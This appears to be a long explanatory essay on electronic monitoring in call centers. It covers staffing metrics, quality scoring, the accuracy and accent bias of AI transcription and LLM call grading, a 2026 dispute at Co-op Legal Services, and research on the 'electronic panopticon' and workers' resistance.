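# What decades of call-center monitoring reveal about AI-driven management of workers

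## What is measured in a call center, and who uses the numbers?

In a call center, employees, usually called agents, handle customer calls or chats that software routes to them. They answer questions about bills, book flights, sell insurance or collect debts. The software also times the calls, so call centers have gone further than most offices in electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to collect data on how employees work. Managers use the data to set staffing levels, coach agents, pay bonuses and discipline agents.

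Call-center work is inbound when customers call the agents, and outbound when agents or a dialing program call the customers, often to sell something. An in-house center serves its own company's customers, while an outsourced center belongs to a subcontractor that handles calls for client firms. Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe (2007) surveyed managers of almost 2,500 centers in 17 countries for *The Global Call Centre Report* and found that 78 percent of the centers handled mainly inbound calls and two-thirds were in-house, but the subcontractors' centers were larger and employed 56 percent of the workers.

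### The path of one call

When a customer calls her bank about a charge she does not recognize, an automatic call distributor puts her in a queue and connects her to the next free agent. To do this, the system must track which agents are talking, which are waiting and which have left their desks, so managers could use the same data to supervise agents with little extra effort. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, lists what these systems already stored: when the call arrived, who got it, how many seconds that person took to pick up, when the call began and ended, how often and how long the caller was on hold, and where any transfer went.

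Average handle time is the mean time an agent spends on a call, including after-call work such as typing a note or starting a refund. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced a sample printout on which an agent named Susannah had taken five calls at an average of 120 seconds, and her colleague Bill four calls at an average of 54 seconds. The printout does not show what the callers wanted, so a supervisor could not tell from it whether Susannah was slow, was thorough, or had harder calls.

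Handle time matters most to the workforce planner, who decides how many agents to schedule for each half hour. If 100 calls arrive in half an hour and each takes six minutes to handle, they add up to 600 minutes of work, enough to keep 20 agents busy without a pause. Twenty agents would be too few, since calls arrive in clumps and the queue would keep growing. The center would need about 25 agents to answer at least 80 percent of callers within 20 seconds, according to a standard formula that the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges more than a century ago. The percentage answered in time is called the service level. Cutting one minute from the average call reduces the workload from 20 agents to under 17.

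At C&P Telephone, a regional phone company, directory-assistance calls averaged 23 seconds in 1987, and every second cut from that average saved $1.3 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers squawk as bosses monitor their telephone 'manners'* (1987). Such savings explain much of the pressure on agents to be brief.

Because a staffing plan works only if people follow it, call centers measure adherence, the share of a shift an agent spends doing what the schedule prescribes, such as taking calls or being on break. An agent who is off schedule for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift scores 95 percent, whether the cause was a long lunch or a distressed customer whose call ran into the break. Agents typically enter a code for what they are doing, and these codes can be very specific. Richardson and Richardson, in *Customer Relationship Management Systems (CRM) and Information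 Ethics in Call Centres*, followed four call-center workers in north-west England for two years, and one of them remembered a code for running to the restroom in tears.

Practice varies from firm to firm, but the numbers usually travel something like this:

| Number | What it records | Main uses | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service level | Share of callers answered within a set time | Staffing, contract targets | Workforce planner, managers, client firm |
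| Average handle time | Mean time per call, notes included | Staffing, coaching, discipline | Workforce planner, team leader, agent; client firm as a total |
| Adherence | Share of the shift spent in the scheduled state | Staffing, discipline | Workforce planner, team leader, agent |
| Quality score | Mark for one call against a checklist | Coaching, bonus, discipline | Quality reviewer, team leader, agent; often the client firm |
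| Sales | Purchases or upgrades per agent | Bonus, coaching, discipline | Team leader, agent, client firm |

Bonuses are usually a modest share of agents' pay. Batt, Doellgast and Kwon (2004) surveyed managers at 472 American centers for *The U.S. Call Center Industry 2004* and found that individual commissions made up 10 percent of agents' pay on average. Group incentives and profit sharing raised the variable share to 16 percent.

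Call centers that work for client firms tend to monitor agents more closely. In the 17-country survey, Holman and colleagues found that subcontractors typically gave feedback and listened in weekly, while in-house centers did so monthly. In the American survey, agents in outsourced centers were electronically monitored for 73 percent of the day, compared with 36 percent in centers that served large businesses. Subcontractors' tighter cost pressure and their need to prove to a client that the work is getting done probably both contribute.

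### Listening to the calls

These times don't show what the agent said, so centers also record calls. In ContactBabel's industry survey, *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), 96 percent of the 207 US centers record calls, and 72 percent of those record every call. A software vendor sponsored the published chapter, so its praise for new software warrants caution, but there is little doubt that nearly all centers record calls.

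Human reviewers often cover less than 5 percent of conversations, according to McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care*. A quality reviewer or team leader picks some calls and marks each against a checklist, which covers whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity, gave correct information, stayed polite and closed the call properly. The result is the quality score.

Some checklists require exact words. Hannah, one of the workers Richardson and Richardson followed, had nearly ten years' experience of call-center work. She had to divide each call into a welcome, an offer of products, a recap and a positive close, and to introduce the recap with the words "and to recap". Supervisors had her stick the phrase on her monitor and tick a star chart whenever she used it. The center later dismissed her for saying something similar instead.

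Small samples also make results depend partly on luck. At C&P a supervisor listened to 30 calls per operator per month, or 60 for new staff, and went over them with the operator at the end of the day. An operator taking 23-second calls back to back for six hours would handle more than 900 a day, so the supervisor heard roughly one call in 600. If one call in 50 goes badly wrong, a random sample of 30 will include none of the bad ones more than half the time. An operator who handles 90 percent of calls properly could score anywhere from about 80 to 100 percent in a given month by chance alone. Thirty calls may be enough for a conversation about manners, but they are weak evidence for ranking or dismissing people. ContactBabel makes a related complaint that a small random sample rarely includes the best and worst calls, which are the most useful for training.

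Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Taming Noisy Women*, Carmi's history of Bell's operators, describes how the Bell Telephone Company in the 1940s had groups of supervisors listen to the same operator together, then talk until they agreed on an appraisal. ContactBabel still recommends that a second person regularly re-check a colleague's scored calls. Automated call scoring removes the sampling problem because software transcribes and grades every call, but the checklist may still not measure anything customers care about.

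Call centers mostly use quality scores to manage individual agents. In ContactBabel's survey, 65 percent of managers called quality review very effective for evaluating agents and identifying their training needs, while only 12 percent said the same of its value to the rest of the company. Managers can use the same scored call to coach an agent or to discipline one. In his foreword to Burgess and Connell's *Developments in the Call Centre Industry* (2006), the management scholar Stephen Deery distinguished between these developmental and punitive uses, and he thought most centers still ran like production lines.

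The Office of Technology Assessment had come to a similar view two decades earlier: whether workers accepted or resented monitoring seemed to depend less on the equipment than on how managers introduced monitoring and what they did with the results. Examples from phone companies in 1987 show how differently the results could be used. C&P had cut the weight of call volume in an operator's review from a third to 20 percent, partly because operators complained of stress. In Milwaukee, a directory-assistance operator lost her job after a supervisor doing routine monitoring heard her chat for 20 minutes with a caller she knew. Her union conceded that she had been wrong to do it, but objected that the supervisor had listened to an entire private conversation.

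### From the switchboard to the home office

Much of this monitoring is older than the computer. By 1987, telephone companies had been listening in on their operators for more than 80 years. Carmi recounts that Bell's engineers timed each step of a connection with stopwatches, and that the company expected operators to answer or disconnect a call within 3.5 seconds on average. Operators were objecting by 1920, when Julia O'Connor, who led the telephone operators' section of an American electrical workers' union, said that secret "headset tests" helped neither morale nor service.

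A supervisor with a stopwatch could time one operator for a while, but a computerized call distributor timed everyone all day. By the late 1980s, this method had spread well beyond the phone companies. *Privacy, Monitoring, and New Technology* describes airline reservation agents whose employer logged the seconds they spent on each caller, the gaps between calls, and the number and length of their breaks.

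Call centers boomed in the 1990s, after telephone transmission had become cheap, as governments deregulated telecommunications and finance and companies found they could move service from local branches into large remote centers. Few banks had call centers for customers before that decade, according to Holman and colleagues, but by 2007 financial services was the largest user of call centers in every country they studied. Batt and colleagues estimated in 2004 that call centers employed about 3 percent of the US workforce.

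Cheap transmission also let companies send calls abroad, mostly to countries that shared a language with their customers. Calls went from France to Morocco, from Spain to Latin America, and from Britain and the United States to India, Ireland and Canada. Offshoring drew more attention than its size warranted, since only 14 percent of the centers in the 17-country survey mainly served customers in other countries. In India the figure was 73 percent, and managers there monitored more intensively than those in any other country surveyed.

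When the 2020 pandemic sent many agents home, internet-based software let managers route, time and record their calls much as they had in the office. By early 2026, 89 percent of the US centers that record calls used cloud-based recording. About a fifth wanted to replace or upgrade their systems, which ContactBabel attributes largely to demand for AI that can analyze every call.

### What the researchers could see

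Call centers attracted researchers because their output is easy to count, the employer's software has already recorded nearly every act, and a great many sites do similar work. Agents in the American survey served an average of 75 customers a day, or about 1,500 in a month of 20 shifts, so researchers can quickly detect a change in speed of a few percent. Typical handle time was 190 seconds across the 17 countries and varied surprisingly little between them, so researchers can compare centers that differ more in their management than in their tasks.

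However, not all of the job can be counted. ContactBabel gives the example of an agent whose very short calls look excellent in the statistics until someone listens to the recordings and finds that he cannot help the customers and is passing them on to colleagues.

The evidence on monitoring comes from ethnographies, surveys and field experiments. An ethnographer spends weeks or months in a workplace, watching, talking to people and sometimes doing the job. In *A Workers' Inquiry in a UK Call Centre*, Woodcock (2014) studied a center that sold insurance to trade union members, partly to test the claim that call centers work as an "electronic panopticon", a prison whose inmates behave because a guard might be watching. Such studies can show how a rule works in practice and what agents hide from their managers, but not how common these things are. Woodcock cautions against generalizing directly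 from one case. He also set out to find resistance, which may partly explain why he reports a good deal of it.

Surveys can show how common a practice is and what tends to accompany it. The large international surveys question managers, who know how often they review calls but can't reliably say how the reviewing feels to agents. Surveys of agents give a better picture of that experience, but agents who are miserable at work may overstate how heavily they are monitored.

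It is even harder to establish what monitoring causes. In the data of Batt and colleagues, outsourced centers monitored most, but they also paid about $25,500 a year, compared with $45,000 in centers for large business customers, and 46 percent of them relied heavily on scripts, compared with 11 percent of the large-business centers. If agents in outsourced centers quit sooner, the cause could be monitoring, pay, scripts or something else. The Office of Technology Assessment found a similar problem in the stress research of the 1980s, which generally failed to separate the effects of monitoring from those of workload, machine pacing, equipment and even lighting.

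A field experiment deals with this directly. The firm or the researcher changes the monitoring for some agents, ideally chosen at random, and compares them with the others as they all do their ordinary jobs. If the groups are large enough and the agents do not influence each other much, the difference between the groups is the effect of the change. But trials need the firm's consent, so the firms with the harshest monitoring are unlikely to take part, and most trials end after weeks or months, too soon to catch harm that builds up over years. The outcomes are also often the firm's own metrics. A ten-second drop in average handle time means that calls got shorter, but researchers would need other data to learn whether customers had to call back.

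## What changes when AI scores every call?

When software scores every call, an agent's quality score no longer depends on which few calls a reviewer happened to pick. The software has to transcribe each call, work out who said what, answer the checklist questions and combine the answers into a score. Many systems also estimate the speakers' emotions, and some prompt the agent during the call. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a manager who sees a score of 84 can't easily tell whether the agent, the customer or a transcription error lowered it.

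### Turning a call into text

If a center records the agent and the customer on separate channels, the channel shows who is speaking. If it stores one mixed recording, software has to work out who spoke when, a task called diarization. Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, tested five leading systems on 197 hours of recordings, and the best had an error rate of 11.2 percent. That rate combines speech the software missed, speech it detected where there was none, and speech it assigned to the wrong person.

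The worst mistake for scoring is attributing the customer's words to the agent. An agent who appears to say "this is a complete joke" will probably fail the question on politeness. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), a test of speaker labeling in meetings, reports that eight systems attributed between 4 and 12 percent of speaking time to the wrong person, even on clean audio. Software should do better on phone calls, because most have only two speakers.

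The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for 12 freely downloadable models on 129 hours of role-played service calls in 14 English accents. The models' average error rate was 6.2 percent for Australian speakers and 7.1 percent for general American speakers, but 13.9 percent for Indian speakers, 14.1 percent for Scots and 14.8 percent for Singaporeans. The most accurate model did better than average with every accent, but its error rate more than doubled from general American speakers (5.0 percent) to Scots (11.1 percent).

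The error rate also depends on how the audio is divided. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 averaged 10.7 percent when people divided the audio into short segments by hand, and 42.9 percent when software cut it every 30 seconds. Real calls may well be harder to transcribe, since most of the speakers in these recordings sat in quiet homes and the sound was clearer than on an ordinary phone line.

Other tests have mostly had similar results. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) found substantial gaps in accuracy between standard English and six accents, including Indian, Filipino and Scottish. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), 16 people read word lists aloud, and four commercial systems from 2022 averaged 20 percent errors for African American speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. But in *PAREDA* (2026), a test on researchers' discussions,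 two of the three systems transcribed Indian speakers' monologues more accurately than Australians'. Because results vary, a center has to test its software on its own agents.

Some failures are more basic. A model can misidentify the language, which may make the transcript useless. Whisper-small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, recognized 98.5 percent of American clips as English but only 74.5 percent of Filipino-accented ones, according to *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026). A transcript can also stop before the call ends. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues interviewed 13 agents at a power company's call center in southern China. One said that the live transcript of a half-hour call might end after 10 or 15 minutes. Software that graded such a transcript would miss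 any solution or polite closing that came after the cutoff.

Most transcription errors do little harm, because a language model can usually follow a call despite them. They matter more when a checklist demands exact wording, as it did for Hannah, the agent whose center dismissed her for not saying "and to recap". If errors fell on words at random, at the average rates Beck and colleagues measured, a program searching for that three-word phrase would miss it 20 percent of the time for a general American speaker and 37 percent of the time for a Scot. Real software would probably do better with a stock phrase, but the Scot would still be at a disadvantage.

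### Putting the checklist to a language model

The software then gives the transcript to a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with questions like "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?" The model answers yes or no and often writes a coaching note.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells call-scoring software. They used 30 questions and balanced the correct answers between yes and no, so random guessing would have scored 50 percent. The models agreed with human markers 82 percent of the time on average, ranging from 66 percent for the weakest model to 94 percent for the best. An agent's score may depend a good deal on which model her employer has bought.

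The researchers also tested whether the model's verdicts depended on details that should not affect them. They changed only the agent's name, for example from John to Sathya, and counted how often the verdict flipped. They did the same with the agent's manner of speaking and with background notes placed above the transcript.

| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Agent's name, to suggest another ethnicity | 6.0 percent |
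| Name, plus expressions typical of that ethnicity | 9.7 percent |
| How polite the agent's wording was | 6.9 percent |
| Note about the customer, such as "VIP" or "has threatened to cancel" | 9.6 percent |
| Agent's past quality scores | 9.0 percent |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4 percent |

Some of these flips are noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But Claude 4 Sonnet, the model with the fewest flips, changed 5.4 percent of its verdicts when such details changed and 1.3 percent when the researchers repeated the question.

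The flip rate is an imperfect measure of bias because it counts changes in both directions. If ethnic expressions turned as many fails into passes as passes into fails, the agents who use them would lose nothing on average. The average penalty is therefore at most the 9.7 percent flip rate, and may be much smaller.

The notes about customers are a clearer problem. An agent has no control over whether a caller is about to cancel, yet such labels changed almost a tenth of the verdicts on the agent. Coaching notes can create a loop. If the model reads last month's "needs more empathy" before it marks this month's calls, the old criticism can help produce a new one. A center can avoid both problems simply by giving the model only the transcript. An instruction to be fair helped a little, cutting flips by 1 to 4 percentage points in seven of the eight models that received it.

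Accuracy also varies by checklist item. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human judges on telecom and retail calls handled by AI service bots. How far the models could replace the humans depended on the quality being judged and the test set-up. A vendor's overall accuracy figure is therefore little evidence of whether its software can judge empathy.

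### Guessing how people feel

A sentiment score is a number that software assigns to the emotion it infers from words or voice. EU law restricts this practice at work. Words alone often don't carry enough information to infer the emotion. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied follow-up calls that an AI service bot made to eye patients, who gave answers of only one or two words about 59 percent of the time. In 30 of these calls, human listeners marked 39 one-word answers as frustrated. Five AI models that read the transcripts caught just three or four of them. Slightly longer answers had the same problem. One patient's "Some of the time" sounded frustrated and another's did not, but the two answers are identical in a transcript.

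Some models did better with the recording. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 when the researchers told it to attend to how the patient spoke, but only four with a neutral instruction. Newer models are not always better at this, since Gemini 3.8 Flash was less accurate with the recording than with the transcript. Even for the two Gemini 2.5 models in the study, the recordings raised overall accuracy by only about 3 points, within the margin of error. The comparison with people puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the listeners could hear the surrounding conversation and the models got each answer alone.

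The models also scored about 8 points higher on actors' speech of similar length, so a vendor that quotes results from acted recordings is probably overstating how well its product works on customers. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) compared models' ratings of emotion in speech with experts' ratings and found a correlation of only about 0.42 for the best model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sarcasm is hard for similar reasons. "Oh, brilliant, thank you" reads as praise in a transcript, and Michael and colleagues cite 2026 research in which voice systems already in use missed both sarcasm and distress.

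Scoring agents on their callers' mood can be unfair even when the system reads the mood correctly. A customer the firm has charged twice is already angry when the agent answers, so agents who take complaints will look worse than those who take new orders. Differences in callers' mood should even out over a month among agents in the same queue, since the system sends the next caller to the next free agent, but they won't even out between queues. Comparing the customer's mood at the start and end of the call is fairer, though it needs two accurate readings.

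### What full coverage fixes

An agent's monthly score is usually the average of the scores on her calls. Suppose an agent handles 90 percent of her calls properly, and the center scores a random sample of *n* calls. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between her score and her true rate, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*). That is about 13 percentage points for five calls and under 1 point for 1,600 calls, about a month's work for a busy agent.

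Suppose the software also wrongly fails 5 in every 100 of her calls because of her accent. Her score will average 85 whether the software marks five calls or 1,600. Marking more calls brings her score closer to 85, not to 90.

This can leave her worse off than sampling did. Suppose the center pays a bonus for scores of 88 or higher, and she has a colleague who also handles 90 percent of his calls properly but whose accent gives the software no trouble.

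| Invented example | Five calls marked | 1,600 calls marked |
|---|---|---|
| His chance of a bonus each month | 59 percent | over 99 percent |
| Her chance of a bonus each month | 44 percent | under 1 percent |

With five calls, each of them needs five passes out of five to get the bonus, and luck hides most of the bias. With 1,600 calls, luck has almost no effect, so he gets the bonus nearly every month and she almost never does. Human reviewers may also be biased against her accent, but their biases probably vary, while a single program makes the same mistake with every agent who speaks as she does.

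Errors that affect all agents alike can lower their scores without changing their ranking. Suppose that software marks 82 percent of calls correctly, with the same accuracy for good and bad calls. An agent who deserves 90 percent then gets 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or 75.6 percent, and an agent who deserves 80 percent gets 69.2. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6.4. If a center switches from accurate human marking to such software and keeps its old targets, agents could lose bonuses even though their work hasn't changed.

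Scoring more calls doesn't reveal either problem, so to find them a center needs people to carefully score several hundred of the calls the software scored, and then has to compare the two sets of scores for each accent.

### Dashboards and live prompts

Managers usually see a dashboard with each agent's average score and a list of the items she failed. The decimal in a score like 85.3 percent makes it look more trustworthy than it is. In the invented example, that score would be almost 5 points too low.

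Some systems also help or correct agents during the call, and agents can tolerate errors more easily in this setting. The agents Qin and colleagues interviewed liked the live transcript, which appeared within about a second and meant they didn't have to memorize addresses. One agent whose headset failed continued the call by reading the customer's words on the screen. They liked the emotion alerts much less. According to one agent, the software relied on volume and often mistook normal speech for a bad attitude. Most agents ignored the alerts and said they could easily hear how the customer felt.

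*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of emotion in customer service conversations, likewise argues that detecting emotion in text does little to prevent a conversation from escalating or to help decide what to say next, because the customer has already expressed the emotion by then. Establishing whether AI feedback improves agents' work would take a randomized trial. But agents can at least ignore a bad prompt, unlike an inaccurate score that counts toward their pay.

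### What British workers report

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 call-center workers in Britain in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centers. In the two sectors they studied, telecommunications and finance, they found that 81.3 percent of agents were under constant voice recording.

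Pannini and Benassi add that the recording typically includes sentiment analysis, but the 81.3 percent figure is for recording, which was common long before AI could score calls. The share of agents whose calls software scores could be much lower.

Union representatives said that measures related to sentiment could change an agent's variable pay, meaning the bonus or commission, by up to 40 percent. If variable pay made up 10 percent of an agent's earnings, as individual commissions did on average in the 2004 American survey, the change would be at most about 4 percent of earnings, or two weeks' pay a year. Union representatives probably hear more about the worst cases than about typical ones.

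Some workers reported their scores had dropped without explanation after the sentiment software arrived. Managers and the outside developers typically told them it analyzed only the technical content of conversations. Many workers doubted this, and many suspected the software was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodivergent workers.

The interviews can't show who is right. The transcription tests make an accent penalty plausible, but scores could also have dropped because the software marks everyone lower than the supervisors did. Agents may not learn much by asking their managers, since many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked.

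Workers felt less negative about the software in centers where they could easily challenge a score and have a manager correct it. In other centers, it was hard to get a manager to review a call. The centers with easy reviews may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the reviews may not explain the whole difference.

Reviews are also a weak remedy for systematic error. The agent in the invented example has about 80 wrongly failed calls a month. At ten minutes per call, correcting them all would take a manager more than 13 hours.

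On October 8, 2026, the Guardian broke the story of a dispute over AI call monitoring at Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that belongs to the Co-op grocery and funeral group. According to the summary in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), a system from OpenAI analyzes calls with customers seeking advice about wills, probate and estates. It assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores, which they use to analyze employees' performance. *'You Are Being Watched'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that the system had been introduced within the previous couple of months and covered dozens of staff, and that the firm also used the data to look for ways to increase sales.

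A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". One anonymous employee said it differed from an occasional compliance check because it meant "being monitored absolutely every word that you say".

The company said that it did not recognize the criticism and that the tool supports staff and makes no decisions, according to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026). It said reviewing every conversation helps it keep standards consistent and coach people better. The company had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and a recent staff survey did not mention it negatively.

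Neither side's evidence is strong. The complaints may come from only one or two people, and workers had had little time to file formal grievances about a system that was about two months old. Even if the tool makes no decisions, as the company says, it is unclear how much weight managers give its scores. The employee, however, objected to the constant monitoring itself, which more accurate software would not change.

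## Did constant monitoring end worker resistance?

The Co-op employee's objection is an old one. Since the 1990s, researchers have argued over whether agents under constant monitoring can still resist their managers, for example by stretching a break or going on strike. The bleakest view is that managers hardly need to intervene any more, because agents who know someone may be watching start to police themselves.

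### The prison and the call center

In 1791 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a prison he called the Panopticon. Its cells form a ring around a tower, where a guard can see into every cell without the prisoners seeing him. He can't watch everyone at once, but no prisoner knows when he is looking, so each has a reason to behave all the time. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later used the design as a model of how modern institutions discipline people.

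Fernie and Metcalf (1998), in *(Not) Hanging on the Telephone*, argued that call centers had made the Panopticon real. A supervisor could see on a screen what every agent was doing at that moment, and could also listen in. They concluded that the screen had "rendered perfect" the supervisor's power and made its actual use "unnecessary".

The researchers had collected their evidence for a different purpose, to find out why some employers tie pay to performance and others don't. They compared four British organizations. Three were call centers: a help desk for social security offices, a London borough's line for paying parking fines, and the classified advertising desk of a daily newspaper. The fourth was a chain of betting shops. Managers filled in a long questionnaire, and the researchers spent two to six working days on each organization, doing interviews, listening to calls and talking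 with employees.

The parking line fits the argument best. Calls arrived automatically, and supervisors had exact figures for each of the 27 agents, who knew nothing about one another's performance. The newspaper hardly fits, because its agents answered when they were ready, had no time limit and filled in their own daily tally sheets. The help desk and the parking line both recognized unions, and the union side at the help desk fiercely opposed a plan to make bonuses vary more with performance.

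Fernie and Metcalf also acknowledged that disaffected agents still avoided work, for instance by saying nothing until the caller hung up. Some of their evidence of total control came from those selling it, including the director of a call-center training business and a software company whose brochure was titled "Total Control Made Easy." Their study is good evidence of what managers could record, but much weaker evidence of how agents behaved.

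### The critics' reply

In *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?*, Bain and Taylor (2000) argued against comparing call centers to a panopticon. They accused supporters of the comparison of technological determinism, the belief that a technology's capabilities determine how people will use it. Software vendors made extravagant promises about monitoring, but managers still had to make the system work, and agents had their own aims.

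Bain and Taylor were also responding to Sewell and Wilkinson, who argued in 1992 that monitoring in factories could undermine collective action because it would expose each worker's smallest deviation and let managers single people out for dismissal. Bain and Taylor's counterexample was Telcorp, a telecommunications call center where workers resisted, the union recruited members and management faced a serious challenge. They wrote that if this could happen at Telcorp, it could happen anywhere.

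Resistance at one call center, Telcorp, refutes the claim that monitoring makes resistance impossible, but it doesn't show that resistance is common. We could conclude that workers can resist anywhere only if Telcorp were among the hardest places to resist. That is doubtful, because unions have long been strong in telecommunications in many countries.

The critics still thought the work was hard. Taylor and Bain (1999) drew on two surveys of Scottish call centers in *'An assembly line in the head'*. The title refers to the pressure of knowing that as soon as one call ends, another will begin. They saw in call centers "an unprecedented level of attempted control", in a passage that Woodcock (2017) quotes in *Working the Phones*. The word "attempted" leaves open whether the control succeeded. According to Hingst's review of the debate, *Perceptions of Working Life in Call Centres*, a year later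 they called it absurd to compare conditions in call centers with those on early assembly lines.

Callaghan and Thompson (2001) analyzed call centers using the economist Richard Edwards's idea of technical control, in which machinery rather than a supervisor sets the pace of work. Edwards divided control at work into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. In a 1990s call center, the call distributor did much of the directing, but evaluation and discipline still took a good deal of human effort because someone had to choose which calls to hear, judge them and decide what to do.

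As late as 2017, Woodcock argued that call centers needed so many supervisors because no electronic system could call an agent to a coaching session or point out what was wrong with her conversation. AI software that scores every call and writes coaching notes now points out what was wrong, and it could easily call the agent to a session too.

### Six months on a sales floor

Woodcock spent six months undercover at a London call center, selling life insurance. A dialing program chose the next number, computers timed breaks to the second, and screens compared the agents' performance. Every week a supervisor met with him one-to-one and set him new targets.

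The company recorded every call. Nobody could listen to them all, but a supervisor could pick out any recording, and a bad one might cost an agent the monthly bonus. Woodcock writes that this fear "kept behaviour in check". Agents therefore behaved on calls somewhat as if they were in a Panopticon, but there was also plenty of ordinary supervision. An LSE article on his research quotes a passage in which Woodcock tries to let a distraught customer end the call, but a supervisor who has started listening orders him to keep pitching.

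Agents took back time outside their calls. Each three-and-a-half-hour session began with a "buzz session" of motivational games and announcements, which had no fixed length. Agents learned to prolong it by asking questions and feigning interest. Supervisors caught on if one person asked too many questions, so agents nodded or raised an eyebrow to get others to join in. They delayed the start of work by up to 45 minutes, more than a fifth of the session.

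Breaks were officially 15 minutes, and a large timer on each screen counted them. But agents used the same break setting for coaching, training and quality meetings, so supervisors couldn't tell from the totals who had overstayed and had to walk along the rows reading the screens. Agents coming back from a cigarette would wait until no supervisor was looking, log in and out to reset the timer, and then go to the break room. When the dialer ran out of phone numbers, agents exchanged glances and put off telling anyone.

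Monitoring works only if supervisors want what the company wants, and these supervisors did not always. They let agents who hit their sales targets go home early, because nothing else motivated people as well. When the manager discovered that agents were logged in for only 79 percent of their paid time, he banned them from leaving before the last half hour. Supervisors got around the ban by taking good sellers to another room for "training", which consisted of games. Supervisors would also lose their own bonuses if errors reached 10 percent, so they kept trainees off the phones when the rate got close.

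Some kinds of resistance failed under monitoring. Woodcock takes his categories of resistance from Kate Mulholland's 2004 study of an Irish call center, where agents faked sales, avoided work, used smoking breaks to air grievances, and quit. At Woodcock's own center, nobody could fake a sale because the quality team reviewed every one. Supervisors fired one man mid-shift after his statistics showed that he was hanging up on customers.

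About 8 percent of the Irish center's staff left each month. In *Calling for Resistance*, Woodcock compares quitting to the first part of a strike, except that workers who quit see no point in making demands. This is a very broad definition of resistance. His colleagues included students, musicians and aspiring actors, and a worker who leaves for a better job does little for those who stay.

Other researchers doubt that all rule-breaking is resistance. Button, Mason and Sharrock, in *Disempowerment and Resistance in the Print Industry?*, studied a print shop where new software tracked operators' output, errors and breaks. The operators had long kept the printing on schedule by reordering their jobs, starting some early and passing work to a colleague with time to spare, so when they subverted the software, they were not necessarily fighting over control. Button and colleagues also cite a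 study of call-center agents who pursued the company's goals in the name of professionalism while resisting some of management's demands.

Monitoring may not be what agents mind most. Maeve Houlihan, who studied call-center management, complained in 2001 that the argument over surveillance had sidetracked critical research. In a passage that Hingst quotes, she says studies had repeatedly found that monitoring was not agents' main concern. She wrote before software could score every call, so this may have changed.

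### Why resistance stayed mostly individual

Woodcock wanted to do more than stretch breaks, so he and several colleagues tried to organize. The center sold insurance to trade union members, but he met only one other agent who had ever belonged to a union. They held secret meetings in pubs. One colleague thought the job wasn't so bad and worried about spoiling the atmosphere. Another could compare a union only to "Dumbledore's army", the students' secret defense group in the Harry Potter books. At the largest meeting, people had little idea what they could change or how to start.

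The union was not much help. Woodcock applied by email and waited a few weeks for a reply. The union assigned him to a branch that covered a wide area and many kinds of work. The branch had just canceled a meeting because too few people were coming, and the next was three months away. An organizer mailed him three membership forms. By then several of the original group had left the company.

Woodcock blames this outcome on several things. Agents worked alone on their calls and saw each other irregularly because of their shifts. Supervisors could fire people on the spot, and few agents knew their rights. Unions had concentrated on wages and mostly left management to decide how people worked, so agents didn't think of targets or timers as things they could contest. Everyone would rather have been doing something else, so leaving was more attractive than a long fight. Surveillance made disobedience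 riskier, but high turnover and insecure contracts would have hampered organizing even without it.

A second case from the book suggests what a more experienced organizer could do. Michael, an activist Woodcock interviewed, worked at a charity-fundraising call center that employed up to 500 people, all on contracts that guaranteed no hours. Managers fired a colleague for "fraud", saying he had skipped calls. He said his screen had frozen, but the personnel manager replied that in that case everybody's would have frozen. So the workers surveyed each other about what happened when the system went down, took about 40 completed forms to the appeal hearing, and got him his job back.

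The group later won the center's first pay raise in six years by threatening to walk out. When the company suspended Michael over an article he wrote for a socialist newspaper, about 50 people met in a pub within a day, and the company eventually reinstated him. This is Michael's own account, and he had unusual advantages. He had learned union work during 15 years in the civil service, and the company feared bad publicity because its clients were charities. But his workplace had the same pressure and insecure contracts as Woodcock's, and its agents still acted together.

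### Acting together in other countries

*The subterranean stream* (Brophy, 2010) collects examples of resistance from around the world. In Australia, van den Broek, Barnes and Townsend found agents who pressed the transfer button a split second before the customer hung up. To a supervisor they still seemed to be on a call, which gave them two or three minutes' rest. The same researchers describe a team of 13 agents who signed a petition against excessive monitoring and relentless work. Their manager urged them to complain individually, and they then received low marks for teamwork in their appraisals.

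Humor could help build solidarity. At a company called Excell, agents openly ridiculed authoritarian team leaders. Taylor and Bain, who studied the company, thought the jokes fed a counterculture that eventually forced managers to reverse a colleague's dismissal. In a ballot across Excell's three call centers, 99.4 percent of votes were for union recognition.

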